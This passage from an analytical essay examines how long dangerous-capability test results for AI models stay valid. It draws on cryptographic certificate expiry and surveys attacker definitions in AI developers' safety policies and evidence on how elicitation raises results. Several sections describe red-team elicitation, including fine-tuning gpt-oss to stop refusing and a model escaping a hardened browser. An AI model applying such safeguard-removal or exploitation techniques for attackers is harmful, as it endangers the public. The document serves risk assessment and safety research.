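These lifetimes run far beyond 2030, so a gradual fall in computing costs can't explain NIST's dates. NIST expects attacks by quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful one could break RSA and elliptic-curve keys with vastly fewer operations than an ordinary computer needs, and a somewhat longer key would not help much. The final plan therefore treats RSA at 128-bit strength no better than RSA at 112-bit strength, while symmetric ciphers with at least 128 bits of strength remain approved. Regenscheid's slides label the strength of RSA-3072 "Classical-128",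 meaning 128 bits against an attacker without a quantum computer.

An encryption key needs an earlier end date than the formula gives, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and wait until breaking them becomes affordable. If the data must stay secret for *s* months, users have to stop encrypting with the key after *t* − *s* months. In the $1 million example, a key for data that must stay secret for five years is safe to use for 78 − 60 = 18 months. Published model weights pose a similar problem, because anyone can keep a copy until better tools bring out the dangerous ability. A developer planning to release weights would have to compare the threshold with the effort it expects attackers to need years later.

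### A loss of 50 bits

The decay rule fails when someone finds a flaw that removes most of the attacker's work. One example is ROCA, a flaw in Infineon's RSA keys that researchers disclosed and named in 2017. Infineon's library created keys faster by choosing their prime numbers from a much smaller and more regular set than it should have. Modules with FIPS certificates contained the flaw, according to 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026).

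A 2,048-bit RSA key should take about 2¹¹² operations to break. The researchers estimated that breaking one of Infineon's would take about 50 years on a single PC. At three billion steps a second, a PC would carry out about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ steps in that time, or about 2⁶². The key's real strength was therefore at most about 62 bits, 50 fewer than its rating. A key that lost one bit of strength every 18 months would take 75 years to lose 50 bits.

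Like the chips in EUCLEAK, the keys had been weak from the start. RSA keys of the same length from other libraries were unaffected, so NIST had no reason to bring forward the date for RSA as a whole. A date based on key length doesn't account for a fault in how one manufacturer generates keys. Users who relied on the 2030 date alone could have kept the weak keys for another 13 years.

### A fixed date or a new assessment

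A fixed end date lets buyers and manufacturers plan ahead. It also doesn't depend on certificate holders being willing to report problems, as the EU's smart-card scheme does.

Choosing how long a rating should last is harder. The decay rule shows how much margin a product must have when it passes so that it is still strong enough when its rating ends.

| Attack cost halves every | Margin for 1 year | Margin for 5 years | Margin for 11 years |
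|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1.3 times | 3.2 times | 13 times |
| 18 months | 1.6 times | 10 times | 160 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 32 times | 2,000 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1,000 times | 4 million times |

The 11-year column corresponds to the longest-lived version 3 terminals. Designers of encryption algorithms can provide a margin of 1,000 by adding ten bits, but a terminal maker can't make its casing 1,000 times harder to open, so terminals need either earlier expiry dates or attack costs that fall slowly. Delays in certification also use up part of the margin. If the five years begin 19 months after a product's release, as with OpenSSL, the certificate expires 79 months after release. If attack costs halve every 18 months, that delay raises the required margin from 10 to about 21.

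Reassessment can give a more accurate answer for each product, but someone first has to notice a reason for it. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, an interview by Zorz (2026), Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University describes an analysis of vulnerabilities that researchers had matched to certified products other than smart cards. About six in ten became public only after the product was certified. Waiting for the end date would leave users exposed to those flaws for months or years, but starting a full evaluation after each flaw would add to queues that already last more than a year.

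NIST has sometimes retired certificates more quickly by removing a whole group that shared a weakness. When it stopped accepting an older kind of random-number generator, it removed 1,332 certificates from its active list in a first batch, as Corsec's *CMVP Has Begun Archiving!* reports. NIST only had to check which generator each module used, without testing the module itself. The method is imprecise, though, because NIST could remove a module that no one had shown to be breakable.

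An AI developer could give each test result an end date and list the events that would end it sooner. In the invented power-station case, with a one-year end date, the January result would have stayed valid for about six months after the hobbyists' program appeared. If the developer had also promised to retest whenever a popular new tool came out, the result would have lapsed in July, as long as someone at the company was monitoring what hobbyists published.

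## AI developers' thresholds that name an attacker and a budget

Before a developer can decide which new tools should make a test result expire early, it needs to know who would use them. Most AI developers describe this attacker in their policies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions from the twelve policies that were public in April 2026. They range from "terrorists" to an expert with a PhD. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. Only Magic, which develops AI for programming, specifies both a deadline and a budget for its attacker.

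### The attackers in the policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, gives early guidelines for the safety documents the company wants before large training runs. The new framework will include those practices, but it was still unfinished at that point.

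The table below uses the wording of version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, as Zhang quotes it. The policy reached version 3.4 in July, and the table's row on novel biological and chemical weapons may be out of date, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for these weapons among the policy's recent changes. The Google DeepMind wording comes from version 3.0 of its framework, the version in Zhang's April survey. A dash means the description doesn't address the point.

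| Policy | Risk | Attacker | Time and money | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | biological and chemical, High | novice with a basic relevant technical background | – | – |
| | biological and chemical, Critical | an expert, or no human at all | – | model may be connected to tools and equipment |
| | cybersecurity, High | – | – | – |
| | cybersecurity, Critical | no human, or someone who gives only a high-level goal | – | model may have added tools |
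| Anthropic, April 2026 | known biological and chemical weapons | people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | – | – |
| | novel biological and chemical weapons | for example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | actors with low to medium resources | – | – |
| | cybersecurity | well-resourced state actors | – | – |
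| Magic, July 2024 | cybersecurity | talented computer-science undergraduate | three months, $1 million of computing | – |

Amazon and Microsoft also describe attackers by their education. Amazon's cyber attacker has an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking, and Microsoft separates people with a science or engineering education from those with a PhD. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, lists the techniques of prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use. Meta measures one cyber ability against work that would take expert teams a month or more, which specifies how long the task would take experts but not how much time the attacker has.

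OpenAI does use time in a threshold that doesn't involve an attacker. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement if, for example, it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on the company's legal duties in California and the EU, fills one of the gaps in the table. Its second cyber tier repeats most of the High threshold's wording but adds that the model helps "small organizations".

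Terms such as "moderately resourced" are vague. Zhang describes a more specific scale that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, uses for people who might steal a model's weights. The second of its five levels is one person with good security skills, a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. An evaluator could set up a test from that description, but not from "low to medium resourced".

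### Three months and $1 million

In July 2024, Magic published a threshold defined by attacker effort. It is met when a malicious person at the level of a talented computer-science undergraduate has a "substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure" after spending three months and $1 million on computing.

A company could test some parts of the threshold directly by recruiting computer-science students, stopping them after three months and capping their computing bill. It would need to define "talented", for example by rank in a hacking competition. The test would also need a replica power grid, because students can't be allowed to attack a real one, and somebody would have to decide what counts as breaking it.

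"Substantial chance" is the hardest part, because it has no number and small trials estimate probabilities poorly. Suppose it means 10%, and the company gives ten students three months and $1 million of computing each. If none of them succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below 10%, the company would need 29 students to all fail, which would take $29 million of computing and more than seven person-years.

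A developer would more likely test the attack in stages and estimate the rest, as smart-card laboratories do when they recover a few bytes of a key. It would then have to justify the estimate, and Magic's wording gives no guidance on how to do so.

The three-month deadline also combines two kinds of effort, elicitation (such as building tools around the model) and the residual effort of getting into the target's network. Better tools would shorten the first and leave more time for the second. Combining them makes the clause a realistic description of an attack, but a failed trial wouldn't show whether the student ran out of time eliciting the model's capabilities or getting into the network.

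If the price of computing halves every 18 months, Magic's $1 million buys about three times as much in December 2026 as it did when the policy came out.

This budget is generous for a criminal or a terrorist. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000. A generous budget makes the threshold stricter, since a model crosses it sooner when the attacker has more to spend. But the budget would still be far too small to represent a government.

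### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers, before testing starts. Recording the attacker in advance, much as researchers register a medical trial, is meant to stop a laboratory from quietly choosing a weaker one after seeing the results.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Closest smart-card factor |
|---|---|---|---|
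| Technical sophistication | prompts through existing apps | invents new AI methods | expertise |
| Prior domain knowledge | none | intuitive mastery | expertise |
| Organizational capacity | one person or a small cluster | institution of 100 or more people | none |
| Operational infrastructure | publicly available resources | large, permanent facilities | equipment |
| Financial capacity | under $1,000 | over $10 million | equipment, through its price |
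| Time horizon | under 24 hours | over six months | elapsed time |

The time tiers have limits at a day, a week, a month and six months. These are close to the smart-card limits, though ENISA's last limit is four months. The money tiers have limits at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million. They cover everything the attacker can buy or rent, which avoids the smart-card method's difficulty with rented machines.

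Zhang separates skill with AI from skill in a field such as microbiology, because the same person can have much more of one than the other. The distinction matters because a model can supply some of the knowledge of biology an attacker lacks, but an attacker who can only use the chat window may never get that knowledge.

The taxonomy has no counterpart to two smart-card factors, secret knowledge of the product and the number of copies an attacker needs. Neither matters much once anyone can download a model's weights, which is the case Zhang is most concerned about. Both could matter for a model that users can reach only through a company's servers, since an attacker may need many accounts and may benefit from knowing how the filters work.

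More importantly, smart-card points rate an attack, while the six attributes rate a person or group. Zhang doesn't add the tiers together. The full grid allows 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 12,500 profiles, and many pairs have no clear order, as with doors rated D10 and E5. Zhang's two examples are a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology with little money and several months, and a criminal gang of five with up to $1 million and only a week. Adding the tier numbers would give the researcher 13 and the gang 15, but those totals would hide that the gang has more money and the researcher has more time.

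The two profiles require different tests. The researcher already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps trained biologists with planning and logistics. The gang lacks knowledge of its target, so the test for the gang should measure how much the model speeds up research on the target over several sessions.

These examples also show that two people could easily assign different tiers. The researcher has little experience with AI beyond basic consumer apps, which fits the lowest tier for technical sophistication, but Zhang assigns the second, for people who run their own models. Zhang also places the gang, which rents its infrastructure, in the tier for attackers who own and control theirs. Agreed examples, like those behind the smart-card table, would reduce such disagreements.

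Magic's clause would fill only part of the grid. Three months falls in the fourth time tier, and $1 million falls on the boundary between the third and fourth money tiers. The clause doesn't specify the student's equipment or skill with AI models.

### Matching the attacker's resources

Several developers have a rule that evaluators should try about as hard as the attacker would. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the full capability that the attacker in its threat model "could extract" from the model. Its testers use the most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (programs built around a model). If the company plans to publish the weights, the testers should also fine-tune the model.

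The EU's Code of Practice has an equivalent rule. Signatories must at least match the elicitation that the relevant misusers could manage and the tools that people are expected to use with the model. Microsoft's rule, as Zhang quotes it, is to extrapolate from the resources used in testing to those available to attackers. Meta also wants to account for attackers' money and their access to computing, restricted materials and laboratories.

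The rule is sensible, but it depends on how the attacker is described. Zhang asks whether evaluators should count a success in any of five attempts or in any of a hundred. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who tries five times has about a 5% chance of succeeding, and one who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance. With a threshold of 10%, the model passes or fails depending on the attacker's patience and budget, which most of the policies leave out. Other kinds of elicitation can also produce large gains, though their size has to be measured.

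Zhang suggests matching the test to the attacker, with prompting alone for the least skilled and fine-tuning for experts, because a novice can't build a scaffold or fine-tune a model. But a novice can download a scaffold that an expert has published. The smart-card method handles this by assuming that the second attacker has the first one's complete script. If AI evaluators made the same assumption, they would test the novice thresholds with every public tool that is easy to install. OpenAI's use of the best available scaffolds comes close to this, though it may include tools that a novice could not operate.

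*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* independently assesses how much the policies specify. Assessors from the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes testing, the median was 17%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion in that part would score only 39% on it.

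The main gap the assessors found was a lack of measurable detail. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because the policies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without conditions that anyone could check. The assessors scored written commitments, not practice, so a company that tests thoroughly but writes vaguely would do badly, though outsiders can only hold a company to what it has written down.

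### When to test again

OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. It monitors new techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". A new assessment is also due if OpenAI changes how people can use an existing model so much that the earlier assessment no longer applies, for example by allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant features.

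The company does all of those things itself. In the invented power-station case, OpenAI would have changed nothing, and the hobbyists' program would have fallen under "as needed".

OpenAI's EU commitments are firmer. Every six months, the company decides whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model will be out within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. A reviewer who looked only at the model's weights could wrongly apply the first exception by missing the effect of a better program built around them.

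OpenAI also has to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risk would no longer hold. This record is similar to the list of events that would invalidate a test result before it expires. Such a list could include the release of a free program that lets the model correct its own code, if someone foresaw it when the list was written.

Anthropic's triggers for a full new assessment used to be more specific. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for one after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Effective compute is a measure of a model's progress that counts better training methods as extra computing power. The six months were calendar time, so nobody had to measure how much elicitation had improved.

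Like an expiry date for a payment terminal, the calendar trigger has the advantage of not relying on anyone to notice a new tool. In the power-station case, it would have led to a new test in July, just as the hobbyists' program appeared. But if the program had come out in February, the old result would have stood for another five months.

Anthropic then rewrote the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, saying it would keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. The current version, 3.4, is organized around published Risk Reports and has a section on their scope and timing, but no longer has a separate section for the re-testing triggers. By August Anthropic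 had also changed the rules on which dates a report covers, according to the August report.

A schedule for reports can work as well as a schedule for tests if each report includes new elicitation on models already in use. If reports reuse old results, their evidence becomes outdated even when they are published on schedule.

### Margins and the limits of ruling out

A developer can also allow for future progress by acting before a model reaches the threshold. SaferAI's assessors recommend safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" but gives no size for them. Its example is a rule about evidence, under which it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

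OpenAI took this precaution in August 2026 with a model called Astra. Early test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it stepped up the testing of its safeguards. From 7 August it also monitored all internal use of Astra with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first to do so. The precaution had put stronger protection in place 25 days earlier.

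The verdict required a good deal of judgement. One way to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but the company suspected some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

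OpenAI reports that Astra used far fewer output tokens (the chunks of text a model produces) than its predecessor to get better results on the V8 test. Because tokens cost money, the number used is a measure of elicitation effort, but the threshold doesn't take it into account. A model that needs $100 of computing to break a browser and one that needs $10 million would both meet the condition, although many more attackers could afford the first.

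In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra reached that level while the update was still in progress, and the company judged it by the old wording.

If a threshold includes a budget, developers can calculate a safety margin. If the cost of getting a given result from a model halves every six months, a developer that retests every six months should give its evaluators twice the attacker's budget, so that a negative result still holds just before the next test. Under Magic's clause, the evaluators would give each student $2 million of computing.

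This becomes impractical when the attacker is a state. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. In a statement Zhang quotes, the company warned that clearly finding that a model was below the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime".

One reason is that tests stop distinguishing between models as scores approach those of human experts. Zhang notes that in August 2025 the best models were already within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Although a low score would have been reassuring, a near-expert one doesn't show whether the model could help a real weapons programme.

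Specifying the attacker's budget would make the question easier to answer. Evaluators can establish whether a particular team got a dangerous result with $1 million in three months, even if they can't establish what the model could ever do for anyone. But a state programme may have years, its own laboratories and hundreds of specialists. No developer can match that in a test, so it would have to extrapolate from a much smaller effort or ask a government to run the test.

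## How far better elicitation moves a model's results

To estimate from a small test what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve, a developer needs to know how quickly a model's results improve with effort. The best measurements come from cybersecurity, where evaluators can let the same model work for longer and see what else it solves.

### More tokens for the same model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an experiment of this kind with Irregular, a security company, and described it in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). Each organization gave a selection of its private hacking tasks to models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, counting both the text a model read and the text it wrote, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's software condensed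 the earlier work so a model could continue after its working memory filled up, and Irregular did something similar.

Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60, so almost any attacker could afford one.

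AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If each doubling of the token budget added the same number of percentage points, this model would reach a 10% threshold at about 4 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million would therefore have reached the opposite verdict with twice the budget.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run and a 30% success rate, that is about $33. The cost per success is high when the token budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go into attempts that have already failed. It measures elicitation effort almost directly, but leaves out the work of building the tools.

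The effect differs in other subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger compute budgets than usual on five public benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Extended limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
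| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in software are small mostly because the usual token limits are already high. AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. McFadyen and colleagues also compared ten models on AISI's hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

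The gains partly depend on feedback. In half of the attempts on the public benchmarks, the test software showed the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Even the lower figure may be too high, because a task counted as solved if any submitted answer was correct, whether or not the model could identify which one.

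An attacker usually knows when an exploit has worked, so the hacking results are fairly realistic in this respect. Someone following a laboratory protocol may wait days to find out that a step failed, and extra computation can't shorten the wait.

Without a way to check answers, more computing may not improve a model's results. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents can organize scattered information into a hierarchy. Raising one model's reasoning setting used 12% more tokens and lowered its average score by 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error. Taking a majority vote of three runs used three times as much computing and added 0.5 points. Picking the best of the three runs would have added 4.5 points, but this requires an answer key, which a real user doesn't have.

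Extra computing also has diminishing returns on tasks where it helps. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems' solutions kept improving, but at the largest budgets, starting a separate attempt was more efficient than continuing the current one.

### How long a task a model can complete

AISI also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon on its hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026 and that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

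Other measurements are similar. AISI used METR's data on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

These trends compare each model with its successors, so they don't show how quickly elicitation improves. AISI limited each task to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable, but its July summary also gives results at 50 million. At the higher limit, the horizon of the best models rises from roughly 2 hours to 14. Raising the token limit therefore adds 2.8 doublings to the measured horizon, which would take about 13 months of new models at the February rate.

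The larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. A 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

A fixed token limit cuts off long tasks first. AISI found that a task a person could finish in a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. One of its simulated attacks on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

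On two simulated networks, AISI found that raising a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill. Newer models made a larger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 of the 32 steps in the company-network attack, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8.

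### A $36 improvement

AISI mostly changed how long a model could work, but in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) also changed how it worked. They gave an imagined attacker an open-weight programming model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and eight hours on one high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could not use a stronger model or outside information.

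The researchers compared several ways to use the budget, including repeated attempts and fine-tuning the model on its own successful solutions. They tested the model on 36 exercises from a hacking competition for high-school students, and it originally solved 58% of them on the first try. The best method had the model revise its instructions after each failure. This raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to that baseline, which would bring it to at least 81%.

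Part of this gain comes from comparing one try with several. An attacker who has a copy of a program can try to break it as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend separate assessments for the two situations. In the invented power-station case, the insider could practise on a copy of the network but might get only one chance at the real one.

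### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI assumed a much richer attacker when it tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model, before publishing it in August 2025. A company can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded, so the researchers wanted to know the worst someone could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialized data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. The attacker could not afford to train a comparable model from scratch.

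The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it with a web browser for biology and a command line for hacking exercises. They used OpenAI's best methods, which few real attackers would have.

They compared the result mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High thresholds.

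| Field | Result of the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | one point above o3 on one test, below it on the others |
| Biology, tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | about level with o3 on average |
| Hacking exercises | below o3; slightly above the original gpt-oss on the hardest set, within the margin of error |
| Simulated network attacks | no success without hints, the same as o3 |

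These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model. The researchers also considered what attackers could already download. In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model scored about three to five points higher than the existing open-weight model DeepSeek R1 did with a browser.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts' baseline. Much of that increase therefore came from effort spent bypassing the refusals.

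The original model had not refused the cybersecurity exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. The researchers also tried other methods, such as training on another model's solutions and choosing the best of several next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but they would be conspicuous on a live system.

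The attacker in Wei's study greatly improved a model's results for $36, while OpenAI's much better-funded attacker barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. The two results are compatible because Wei's exercises were easier and allowed repeated tries, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively for this kind of work, which left less to gain. A developer therefore can't measure the elicitation gain on one model and add it to another model's score.

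Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's limit. Their training dataset was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not fine-tune the rival models. Their test nearly applies an effort-pegged threshold, because it specified the attacker's skills and approximate budget. But it measured success by comparison with o3, whereas an effort-pegged threshold would specify a dangerous result.

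### Measuring enhancements in training compute

In an earlier survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure all such improvements on one scale, by how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with an enhancement as a plain model trained with *C′*, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*. A gain of 5 means the enhancement improves performance on that task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute.

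Most of the enhancements studied improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by more than 5 would, and some matched a multiple of more than 20. Asking a model to reason step by step was equivalent to more than 9 times the training compute on many benchmarks, but each answer took about ten times as much compute to produce. Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine was equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute on some tasks, and used about 0.1% of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1%, which means that many people who could never train a leading model could still improve one.

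The researchers drew these estimates from published results and ran no experiments of their own. Many of the figures are minimums. A gain in mathematics is also weak evidence of a similar gain in biology. They concluded that developers might need a safety margin.

Later work measured the improvement directly. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a software benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. The token-budget experiments reported a curve of results across token budgets, which shows whether the model was still improving when the test ended.

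Some of the 2023 techniques have also become standard. Reasoning models work step by step without being asked, so prompting them to do so should help less than it did in 2023.

### Why an old model becomes more useful to an attacker

In the power-station case, the hobbyists' program improved the technique and left the model alone. Cheaper computing has a different effect. It lets an attacker use the same technique for longer, or make more attempts, for the same money. If both changes are steady, their rates add up:

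1/d = 1/d₁ + 1/d₂

Here *d₁* is the halving time from better technique, *d₂* is the halving time from cheaper computing, and *d* is the halving time of the total cost. If technique alone halved the cost every 12 months and cheaper computing halved it every 24, the total would halve every 8 months.

An attacker can also use a newer model to help the old one, for example by writing the program around the old model, producing training examples for it, or doing the steps that are hardest for it. There is little evidence on how much this helps. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations improved it about as much as using ten times the training compute would. But when OpenAI trained gpt-oss on successful hacking solutions from a precursor of o3, gpt-oss's results did not improve.

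Helper models are easy to obtain. AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Helpers also make it harder to tell which model is dangerous. If a newer model does nine-tenths of the work, the older one may contribute nothing. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help from their experiment partly for this reason.

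An evaluator could separate the causes by repeating January's test in stages in December. Running the old program at December prices would show the effect of cheaper computing, and switching to the new program would show the effect of better technique. The evaluator could then add the helper, and then run the helper without the old model. If the last two results were the same, the old model would not be adding to the danger.

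### How fast the cost of a capability falls

Most estimates of falling costs follow the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of a given score in science, mathematics or software fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they used only open-weight models, whose prices should be closer to the cost of running them, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They estimated that better algorithms lowered the price by a factor of about three a year.

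*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates of how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Epoch AI, a research group, found much faster price declines, of 9 to 900 times a year, on six benchmarks over three years. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked the price of tokens from cheap and mid-priced models without holding the models' ability constant.

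The table converts these rates into halving times.

| What gets cheaper | Source | Halving time | Price after a year of something that cost $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | figure used by Gundlach and colleagues | 23 months | $7,000 |
| Tokens, by price class of model | Du | 13–19 months | $5,300–6,400 |
| Fixed score, algorithms only | Tadepalli | 9 months (range 4–20) | $4,000 |
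| Fixed score, algorithms only | Gundlach and colleagues | 7.6 months | $3,300 |
| Fixed score, all causes | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.6–5.2 months | $1,000–2,000 |
| Fixed score, all causes | Epoch AI | 1.2–3.8 months | $11–1,100 |

The two estimates for algorithms are not independent, because Tadepalli relies mainly on the work of Gundlach and colleagues. Tadepalli also notes that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines it found are recent and may not last. Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower partly because they count the price of a whole benchmark run, and newer models often use more tokens per answer.

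How fast the price falls also depends on how hard the task is. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold in a year (halving every 2.4 months), while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold (halving every 16 months). For software engineering, they had too little data to be sure that the price had fallen at all.

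None of the benchmarks in the table measures an attack. The fast rates come largely from replacing old models with newer ones that do the same work for less money, which doesn't make the old weights more capable. For one unchanged model, cheaper hardware alone suggests that costs halve about every two years, and better technique would shorten that time by an amount nobody has measured well. The faster rates suit a threshold based on what attackers can do with any model they can get.

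The choice of halving time greatly affects how long protection lasts. Under the decay rule, protection against an attack that costs 20 times the attacker's budget would last about eight years with a halving time of 23 months, but only 16 months with a halving time of 3.6 months.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The most useful experiment would test the same model weights every six months with the best tools then available. None of the studies described here did that. AISI varied the token budget, Wei and colleagues varied the technique, and the price studies compared different models. A developer has to estimate drift by combining all three, although each used different tasks.

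Benchmarks also become too easy. In May 2026, AISI's set of hacking tasks had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons for the newest models. The longest task at that point was 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, its 14-hour estimate for July extends beyond the tasks it tested. Once a model solves every task, better elicitation can't raise its score, so the drift seems to stop.

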